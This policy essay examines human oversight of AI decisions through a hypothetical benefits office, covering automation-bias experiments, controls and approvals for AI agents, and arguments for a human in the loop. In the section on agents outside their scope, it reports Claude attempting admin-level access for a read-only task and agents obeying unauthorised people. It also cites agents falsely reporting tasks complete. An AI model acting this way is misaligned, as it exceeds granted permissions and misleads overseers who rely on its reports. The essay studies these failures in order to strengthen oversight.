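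*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a newer trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated its recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light is inexpensive, but it is a second opinion from other models, so it would fail on errors that all of the models make, which are the ones an office most needs a person to catch.

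### Skill loss and the ironies of automation

A reviewer's ability to catch errors may also decline over time. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained why in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate. They also expect the operator to take over when the system fails, but the work is hardest then, and the operator is out of practice.

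Bainbridge noted that monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If the system makes the decisions because it is better at them than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge whether they are right. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely need to correct, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

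Her argument implies that human review is even less likely to improve decisions than the arithmetic suggests. An officer who reviews three files an hour, using software that is 99 per cent accurate, meets an error about once every 33 hours, or once in a working week. To improve on the software, the share of errors the officer corrects must be more than 99 times the share of correct outputs she reverses, yet she gets very little practice in finding errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists reduced vigilance after a run of accurate outputs as one way human review fails.

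The evidence for skill loss is mixed, and the best-known studies are again about bowel examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study from Polish clinics that had introduced AI to detect polyps. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of cases before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

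A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same effect by following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after losing it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after losing AI was no better or worse than their rate before it. Experienced doctors stayed at about 27 or 28 per cent throughout, so AI neither helped them nor reduced their skill.

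The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and most doctors had used the AI for only about 100. The margin of error allows for a modest loss of skill but just excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Neither study covered the effects after ten years, or the effects on people who learn the job with AI from their first day. For a benefits office, the last group is the most worrying, because officers who have never decided a claim unaided have no earlier skill to fall back on.

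### How often officials override

An office cannot learn from experiments what its own staff do, and few public bodies publish how often their officials depart from a score. The available figures suggest that officials defer heavily to scores, as the lenders did in the SCHUFA case. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

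An override rate is hard to interpret by itself because it counts both corrections and mistakes. In the symbols used above, it equals *aw* + (1 − *a*)*c*. The officers with the 90 per cent accurate software override 85 decisions in 1,000, and 45 of those overrides are wrong, although a rate of 8.5 per cent might suggest healthy independence. A very low rate does limit the share of errors that people could have corrected. If the Polish software was wrong about one person in ten, clerks who changed one profile in 100 could have corrected at most a tenth of its errors. But if it was almost never wrong, clerks with the same rate could have corrected every error without adding any.

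The value of human oversight therefore depends on whether officials override the right cases. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. It cites child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and studies in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing in which oversight failed to prevent discriminatory decisions. An office can find out whether its own oversight works by having second readers check the overrides and a sample of the cases in which officials agreed with the algorithm.

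### Old experiments and newer systems

Most of these findings come from systems weaker than those of 2026. The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis date from before mid-2023. The Joint Research Centre used small statistical models trained on data from 528 people, the Norwegian clinics used a specialised image detector, and the first of the diagnostic trials used GPT-4. *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI but includes only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review is slow, many of its experiments must have used models that companies have since replaced. The most recent test of a named model here used ChatGPT-5.1, which also has successors.

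More accurate AI systems probably help people more than the older experiments suggest, because they give better advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained most from AI where the AI system was stronger than they were. But more accurate systems are also harder to improve on, so synergy should become rarer in tasks where people's own abilities stay the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that where AI is already stronger at decisions that can be scored as right or wrong, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless the collaboration was carefully designed.

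Results from experiments with planted errors go out of date more slowly, because the researchers chose the errors and the model's general ability matters less. These experiments may even understate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language could make a wrong answer more persuasive, but the studies it found did not test this. The trials also put errors in about a third to a half of the later or optional recommendations, which gave participants much more reason to stay suspicious than an officer who meets one error a week.

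### When joint work helps

People can add most when they have information the system lacks. An officer who telephones a claimant may learn that a missing payslip exists or that an employer has closed, which software limited to the file cannot take into account. If both use the same file, the officer can contribute only better judgment, and on many routine claims she will not have it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that an AI system may also offer little independent information to the person it advises. An office could test this by comparing the errors that officers and the system make separately. If both get the same claims wrong, combining them will not help much.

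Dividing the work is one way to use such differences. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. The comparison was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the result justifies running trials but does not yet support a design rule.

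Well-judged trust means checking most carefully where the system is most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, officers who reviewed all 1,000 claims lowered accuracy from 90 to 89.5 per cent. Suppose they instead review only the 200 claims that the software rates as least certain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. With the same skill as before, they correct 24 errors and spoil seven right answers, so accuracy rises to 91.7 per cent for a fifth of the work. The gain depends on the software flagging the claims it is most likely to get wrong, and on the law allowing the office to let the software decide the other 800 without review.

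Time matters mainly because checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Extra time doesn't help an officer who doesn't know what to check or has no second source to check it against.

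Experimenters have neglected feedback more than any other condition. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants no chance to learn from results. Studies that told people how their decisions turned out showed somewhat higher synergy. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. This difference is tentative because it compares separate studies, but it would help account for the mixed results of explanations alone. The article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

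A benefits office gets little useful feedback on its decisions unless it arranges some. Claimants it wrongly refuses may appeal months later, but those it wrongly pays seldom report the mistake. Officers who learn only from appeals will hear only about wrongful refusals, and may gradually become more lenient without knowing it. With test files planted among the real claims, they could learn about both kinds of error within days.

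## Human control over AI agents

Most experiments on joint decisions end when a person accepts or rejects a recommendation. An AI agent may act without waiting for that decision. In a benefits office, a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim does no harm until an officer signs it, but an agent that wrongly stops a payment may leave a family without rent money before any officer opens the file.

An agent also takes many small actions, and each can be sensible even when the overall pattern is not. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group head whose AI agent handles her email and calendar. Over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a slot that is already full. Most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She might have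 approved each refusal, but she would object to the pattern because supervising students is part of her job.

An AI agent needs permissions to act, such as access to a database or authority to send money. A mistake can then spread to every system the agent can reach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

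*Human-in-the-Loop for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy brief from Dubai's Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, concludes that people are becoming less able to manage or interfere with AI's autonomous decisions. It attributes this to AI agents, growing volumes of data, faster hardware and complex networks of outside developers. The brief is about how governments can keep people involved throughout a system's life, from funding and building it to taking it out of service. For a benefits office that buys its agent from a supplier, much of that involvement comes before the agent handles its first claim, when the office decides what to buy and on what terms.

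### Four hundred actions an hour

Suppose the office's agent takes 400 actions an hour. If an officer spent 30 seconds checking each action, an hour of the agent's work would take 3.3 hours to review. The office would need more than three officers to check one agent, and would probably do better to have them decide the claims themselves.

Now suppose only 5 per cent of the actions are consequential, such as stopping a payment or sending a refusal, and the rest are steps such as opening a file or adding up payslips. Checking 20 consequential actions for three minutes each takes an hour, so one full-time reviewer working without breaks is enough.

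This result depends on sorting the actions correctly in advance. Suppose the sorting rule sends the reviewer 18 of the 20 consequential actions and 19 of the 380 routine ones.

| Arrangement | Actions checked per hour | Review time per hour | Consequential actions unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything for 30 seconds | 400 | 3.3 hours | 0 |
| Perfect sorting, three minutes each | 20 | 1 hour | 0 |
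| Imperfect sorting, three minutes each | 37 | 1.85 hours | 2 |

The rule classifies 95 per cent of the actions correctly, yet the office needs almost two reviewers, and 280 consequential actions go unchecked in a working month of 140 hours. A narrower rule would save the reviewers time but would probably miss more consequential actions.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can work on other claims while it waits for an answer. If it stopped for three minutes at every consequential action, it would spend half its time waiting and complete only 200 actions an hour. If it carried on with the same claim, it would complete 20 more actions before the reviewer finished, and some of them might depend on an action she then rejected.

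Actions are hardest to sort when their importance depends on context. Asking a claimant for a payslip is routine, but an agent that sends the request to the wrong person may reveal that somebody has applied for benefits. A rule based only on the type of action would treat both messages alike. A series of routine actions can also do harm that no rule about single actions would catch, as the case of the research leader's agent shows.

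### How people respond to approval requests

Even perfect sorting does little good if the reviewer approves everything she receives. The best field data on this come from coding agents, which ask a programmer's permission before they run commands or change files. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

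That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A reviewer in the benefits office who receives 20 requests an hour would reach 50 requests in two and a half hours.

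If one of the agent's 20 consequential actions each hour is wrong, it makes seven errors in a seven-hour day. A reviewer who did no better than the testers would stop about one of them. She would probably do better, because she has three minutes for each action and knows that finding errors is her job, while the testers were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrongly stopped payment may look much like a correctly stopped one.

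These figures come from the company itself, which published them to argue for replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But they are consistent with the medical experiments, in which doctors often followed wrong advice that researchers had planted.

Many users avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on another of the company's studies, describes how experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. These users are moving from being in the loop to being on the loop, and their interruptions suggest that they still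 pay some attention.

People examine plans more critically than single steps. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to approve single steps. They may reject many plans out of taste rather than concern about safety, and the rate does not show whether they reject the right ones. But a plan lets a person see how the steps fit together. An officer who reads "check the rent, write to the employer, stop the payment" can object before the agent contacts the employer.

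### Limits on permissions

An office can also reduce the need for review by limiting what the agent can do. Singapore's framework starts with such limits. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A revised version in May took account of feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

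IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do at scale. It distinguishes between what an agent can do with its tools and permissions (its "action-space") and how freely it can decide how to reach a goal (its autonomy). The benefits office can restrict either one. For example, it could let an agent read claims but not change them. That agent would have a small action-space, even if it decided for itself which files to read and in what order. An agent that must follow a fixed procedure has little autonomy, but it could still do serious damage if it can send money.

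IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access it needs, and enforcing limits through the surrounding system wherever possible. The office could instruct its agent never to pay more than 500 euros, but the agent might misread or lose track of the instruction. A payment system that rejects larger sums from the agent's account does not depend on the agent's behaviour. In one of the framework's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use specific employee records and transfer up to a set total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

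In another case study, Dayos, a business software company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. The company scored each type of request in advance on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, are in the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
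- About 30 per cent, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, are in the middle tier. The agent finds the probable cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it.
- The remaining 10 per cent, including security changes, are too risky for the agent, so people handle them.

The case study shows how to divide the work, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how well the division performs. It also shows how hard it is to judge whether an action is reversible. Dayos puts requests for access in the lowest tier because an engineer can withdraw access granted by mistake, but withdrawing it doesn't undo the disclosure if an employee has already read a confidential file. The benefits office can likewise restore a stopped payment in a minute once it finds the mistake, but by then the claimant may have lost her home.

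### Approval, logs and a responsible person

For the remaining actions, IMDA recommends human approval at significant points. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users can add their own limits. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default. This default needs some care in the benefits office because, although it protects claimants from unapproved refusals, it can also harm them by blocking urgent rent payments.

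IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, because a reviewer given pages of raw data may miss the important line. For high-risk actions, organisations can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects the request. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval by default, while permission to edit them lasts for one session. It also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language.

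IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving without looking. The 3 per cent rejection rate in Claude Code would therefore be a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem. Planted requests, like the test files in the benefits office, would show more directly whether reviewers notice errors.

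Logs let an investigator find out which agent made a wrong payment, with whose permission, and what happened next, but unlike approval, they cannot prevent the payment. For this to work, the log must record what happened in the payment system as well as the agent's own account. IMDA warns that the reasoning an agent writes out may not faithfully explain its actions. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which some deployed agents reported a task as complete when the system showed that it was not.

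IMDA also recommends giving every agent its own identity and linking it to whoever is accountable for it. A user should not be able to give an agent more authority than she has. If an officer may approve payments of up to 500 euros, her agent should have the same limit or a lower one. But the link can be to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. In the last two cases, a wrongly refused claimant who traces the decision to "Housing Team" or to another agent still does not know which person must answer her. A stricter rule would require every link to lead to a named person who has the power to suspend the agent.

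In practice, controlling agents takes more than one person. At PwC Singapore, where a group of agents drafts sections of internal reports, the owner of each use case remains accountable for its responsible use and human oversight. A separate team builds and monitors the agents, risk specialists advise on controls, and employees check each draft before using it. The benefits office could divide the work the same way if the accountable person had enough authority over the others to act on a warning.

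### Setting the terms before the agent starts

Permissions and approvals control what an agent may do, but they don't tell it what matters when two permitted actions conflict. Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight" to deal with this. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes down the purposes, limits and values that should guide it. She later examines what it did and revises the document. They call this document a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content. For the benefits office, it might include:

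- **Purposes.** The agent should process housing renewals within ten days, but accuracy takes priority over speed.
- **Limits on authority.** It may consult the tax register but may not contact employers.
- **Considerations.** A claimant who replies late may be ill, so a missed deadline alone is weak evidence that a claim is invalid.
- **Triggers for human involvement.** An officer must approve every refusal, and the head of the office must receive a warning if the share of stopped payments rises by a quarter in a week.

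The proposal builds on the account of a human supervisor's role given by Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten levels of automation. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Watching an agent closely enough to judge each action defeats the purpose of using one, so Baum and colleagues shift most of the supervisor's effort to planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards. The supervisor still monitors and intervenes, but mainly when one of the triggers occurs.

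People have long delegated work to employees in a similar way, but employees also learn things that nobody writes down. A new secretary soon learns that the head of a research group makes time for her students, and can ask when unsure. An AI agent may not learn this reliably, so the head of the group has to state it. In terms of meaningful human control, the agenda is meant to make the agent track her broader reasons as well as her immediate instructions.

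The user cannot state all her priorities in advance, and a closed list of rules would not work well. For example, she may generally want the agent to decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing an article. Baum and colleagues therefore treat most entries in her list as reasons that other reasons can outweigh. They expect her to discover some of her priorities only when she sees what the agent did without them. After the agent has declined requests from students for a week, she adds the commitment to supervision that she had not thought to write down.

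The method has three technical requirements. The system must represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. Its records must let a person compare a long series of actions with the agenda. And the agent must follow a revision soon after the person makes it, without anyone retraining the whole model.

Later inspection can also reveal types of action that were wrongly classed as routine, so that the office can correct the mistake. In the benefits office, the agent takes 380 routine actions an hour that nobody checks, or 53,200 in a working month. Checking a random 1 per cent for 30 seconds each would take about four and a half hours. A sample of single actions could still miss a harmful pattern, so the office would also need to compare totals, such as how often the agent stops payments to claimants who reply late.

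### Answering for an agent's mistakes

Suppose the head of the office writes a careful agenda and checks the results every week, but the agent still sends a claimant's medical letter to the wrong address, an error nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that she owes the claimant an explanation even though she did nothing wrong. They call this duty to give reasons "strict moral answerability", a term from co-author Maximilian Kiener, who holds that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. She is to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

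The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and the head had no such opportunity if she could not have foreseen the mistake. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. Her role required her to protect claimants' medical information, and she was acting on that duty when she wrote the limits on what the agent could send. Kiener's reply is a convincing reason to make her explain herself. It would be a weak reason to punish her, and Baum and colleagues do not use it to justify punishment.

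If the agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer as well. The office and the provider then each owe a full explanation. This would prevent them from sending the claimant back and forth, but it would not decide who pays her compensation. Baum and colleagues leave that question open.

Their account has a more serious limit for public bodies. It covers one person who supervises one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can apply where an institution is in charge or several people share oversight. A benefits office is an institution, and its managers, officers and supplier would all influence the agenda. The office can still use the method, but would first have to decide who writes the agenda and who can change it.

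Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that an agenda and a file of inspection reports could create an illusion of control, since an office might complete the documents every month without changing anything the agent does. The work takes time, and claimants can challenge the results only if they have a recognised right to do so and the means to use it. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification". If it did, an office that wrote one might become the system's provider.

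### How companies divide the work with coding agents

Some companies no longer require a person to approve each step an AI agent takes. According to Anthropic, engineers on one team at Adobe receive finished code changes for review, and research agents at Nuro run overnight and return their results by morning. An automated check reviews the agents' actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

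OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. This resembles Licklider's division of labour, in which people chose the goals and computers did the routine work, except that the computers' work now includes some research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

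Reviewing an AI agent's work after it is finished works better for code than for benefit claims. A programmer can usually reject a finished change before it reaches users, but an officer who reviews a completed claim may find that the agent has already stopped the payment. A person therefore has to review consequential actions on benefit claims before they take effect, even if the agent does everything else alone.

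### Agents outside their authorised scope

Agents sometimes try to do more than people have authorised. Anthropic describes three actions that Claude attempted inside the company and the automated check stopped. In one case, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing. Baum and colleagues also cite tests in which deployed agents obeyed people who had no authority over them.

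These findings strengthen the case for having the surrounding system enforce permissions instead of relying on written instructions alone, because an agent that does not reliably stay within its scope may also ignore the limits in an agenda. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents need anticipatory oversight and current technology cannot meet the three demands of that oversight.

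A benefits office can postpone using an agent, but it usually cannot test for itself whether the agent meets these requirements. IMDA advises organisations to require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to limit the use of agents that lack security features. The office's contract could also require the supplier to report how often the agent exceeded its permissions in testing, and to report again after every major update.

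## Whether collaboration can be the foundation of regulation

Many measures for controlling AI agents, such as spending limits, tests and duties on suppliers, work without anyone reviewing individual decisions. Regulators could therefore treat human involvement as one safeguard among several instead of building the rules for AI around it. Supporters of the collaboration principle give four main reasons for basing regulation on it: people catch the system's errors, the state owes people a human decision, somebody must answer for harm, and people should keep good work. These reasons rest on different premises and lead to different rules.

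### Catching errors

Legislators often defend human review as a check on mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The policymakers often appealed to human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protects either.

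Regulation based on human-AI collaboration assumes that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In experiments, people working with a system that is better than they are tend to do worse than the system alone, and Green reports similar problems outside the laboratory. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

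If accuracy is the aim, the law should require an office to test its officers and software together, and to reorganise or drop the officers' review if it adds more errors than it removes. A legislator who would still require the review in that case must have a reason other than accuracy.

### A right to a human decision

One such reason is that a claimant may deserve a human decision even if software would decide more accurately. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to give reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right. For example, a claimant can sometimes take part without a human decision-maker,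 by submitting evidence to software, and many human officials decide from a file without meeting the claimant.

Huq would usually prefer an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the statistical sense, software is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claimants it rates as 70 per cent likely to be entitled really are. A useful right would also have to set a standard for accuracy, because calibration in this sense is not enough. If 800 of 1,000 claimants are entitled, software that rates every claimant as 80 per cent likely to be entitled is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good claim from a bad one.

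Huq's criticism does not rule out a narrower right to a human decision. Green describes the dilemma of officials such as judges and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to individual circumstances. Suppose the law lets the benefits office accept a late claim for "good cause", and a claimant missed the deadline because she was caring for a dying neighbour. Software can show how officers treated similar claims, but if the case is new, somebody has to decide whether caring for a neighbour counts. Checking whether her rent is above a fixed limit requires no such judgment. The law could reserve decisions on good cause for a person and leave the rent check to software.

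In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions need legitimate procedures as well as good results, and that rule by algorithm threatens legitimacy by limiting the public's opportunities to take part in the process and understand it. He doubted that either resisting algorithms or adapting to them could solve this without sacrificing other things people value. Having an officer sign the decision doesn't solve it either, because she may understand the software no better than the claimant does. Danaher's argument better supports publishing the decision rules, debating in public whether to use the software, and giving reasons that a claimant's adviser can examine.

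A right to human review after the decision also depends on claimants using it. If the software wrongly refuses 50 people a month and ten of them ask for a review, the right doesn't help the other 40. Some may not know they have the right, because the organisation doesn't know either. Britain's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to a legal briefing published by Chambers, the regulator found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

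### Somebody to answer for harm

The argument from responsibility depends on the assumption that nobody will answer for a decision unless a person made it. But even when no person made the decision, strict liability can provide compensation and the head of the office can explain it.

Adding a human reviewer can even make it harder to determine who is responsible. Green warns that suppliers and public agencies can use human oversight to shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto front-line staff, who become the "moral crumple zone". *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, similarly criticises powerful developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, since those organisations are often less able to identify risks.

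The responsibility claim therefore calls for rules that specify who must pay and who must explain, based on each party's control over the system. A reviewer who must justify her own decision still has a reason to look at the file, but this helps only if she has the time and power to act on what she finds.

### Keeping and improving work

The first of legal scholar Frank Pasquale's *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives an economic argument for a similar preference. If developers concentrate on making machines imitate humans, as in Alan Turing's test, machines become better substitutes for workers, who then lose economic and political bargaining power. If AI augments people instead, they keep the power to insist on a share of the value they help create.

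*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticises the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague, insufficiently tested and only weakly supported by economic history. The benefits office shows why the distinction can be vague. Without software, 1,000 claims a month at 40 minutes each take 667 hours, the work of five officers. In the compliance case for the AI Act, checking the software's recommendations, along with tests and training, takes 237 hours, the work of two. The software augments the two remaining officers, who have real authority over every claim, but automates the work of the other three.

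A workplace can therefore have exemplary human oversight and still lose more than half its jobs. Oversight may not even protect the bargaining power of the workers who remain, because an employer can replace two officers more easily than five. Brynjolfsson wants governments to remove the excess incentives for automation over augmentation, without slowing technology down. He does not propose a human reviewer as the remedy. Retraining and collective agreements also address the labour argument more directly than a rule about who signs a decision.

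### One rule for consumers and jobs

South Africa's draft AI policy is an example of what can go wrong when one rule combines these aims. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), published for comment on 10 April, called for a "human in the loop" in critical AI decisions. Under the draft, AI would not replace human decision-making, particularly in critical government functions, and consumers could choose to deal with a person where feasible.

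Critics objected that the government was using this rule to protect jobs as well as consumers. In ITWeb's *South Africa’s draft AI policy puts ‘jobs first’ amid automation shift* (2026), Bruce von Maltitz, chief executive of 1Stream, argues that a firm replacing 1,000 call centre agents with AI could keep one, dismiss the other 999 and still claim to have a human in the loop. He sees the rule as a safeguard for consumers, and wants incentives and retraining for workers. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst, agrees that a blanket rule cannot protect jobs, and warns that it could make companies less competitive.

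A stricter rule, requiring people to review every consequential decision, would keep more than one agent but still far fewer than 1,000. If the agents handled 50,000 calls a day and 4 per cent involved a consequential decision, such as cutting off a customer's electricity, reviewing those 2,000 decisions for three minutes each would take 100 hours, or 15 people working seven-hour days. If the law instead made the company keep all 1,000 agents, they might only read out the AI system's answers, with no power to restore anyone's electricity. The company could therefore obey the first rule while cutting most of the jobs, or obey the second while leaving people no control over decisions.

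The critics' argument is stronger as a warning about such rules than as a full account of the draft. The passages on human control cover oversight, security and accountability, and do not mention jobs. An official from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies told ITWeb's AI summit that a separate section on skills was meant to address job losses through retraining. The department also proposed an ombudsperson to hear complaints about AI decisions, independent certification of high-stakes systems, and an insurance fund for people harmed when liability is hard to determine. Still, readers could easily take the instruction to organisations that AI should not replace human decision-making as a promise about employment, especially because the policy also calls for AI to augment human labour.

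On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). It was formally withdrawn in a government notice of 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). At the time, officials aimed to publish a revised version for comment in January 2027, but on 31 October Whitehead reported that it would not appear before March (*South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026).

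Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly. In CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, he calls the lapse proof of the need for "vigilant human oversight". It is also evidence that human involvement guarantees little. Officials drafted the policy and the Cabinet approved it, but it was journalists at News24 who discovered the false references. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reports that Malatsi admitted internal checks had not found them first.

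### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green objects to oversight policies because evidence shows that reviewers often fail, and also because a promise of human review can persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County's human services department similarly argued that its child-welfare algorithm would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its staff were willing to use their own discretion.

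Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm in a decision. It would not be allowed to use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also need evidence that its planned form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish its justification and evidence and wait for democratic review and approval.

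For the benefits office, this would mean running a trial that compared officers' decisions with and without the software, and publishing the results before buying the software or using it on real claims. Many existing policies allow the office to buy the software first and rely on its officers to catch the errors.

Some of Green's evidence comes from reviewers with poor information, little feedback or a badly designed task. But his proposal allows for this, because an agency that organises its reviews well can show that they work. Democratic approval is a more difficult problem, because a council that knows little about statistics might approve a faulty system after a short debate, and the vote could make the system look more legitimate than any reviewer would. Publishing the evidence reduces this danger if some outsiders have the time and skill to challenge it.

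Green objects to relying on a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, but he does not want to abolish human involvement. Under institutional oversight, people exercise authority earlier, when they decide whether to use the system at all. This resembles a human in command more than a human in the loop.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

A legislator who requires a human reviewer may have several purposes in mind without saying which matters most. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguished nine roles that the human might serve. These roles would require quite different things of an officer in the benefits office.

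| Role | What the officer is there to do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias | Time, evidence and feedback |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the software in an emergency | Practice without the software |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Access to the grounds for it |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Power over the result |
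| Stand-in | Show that somebody has considered the case | A visible part in the process |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Freedom from speed targets |
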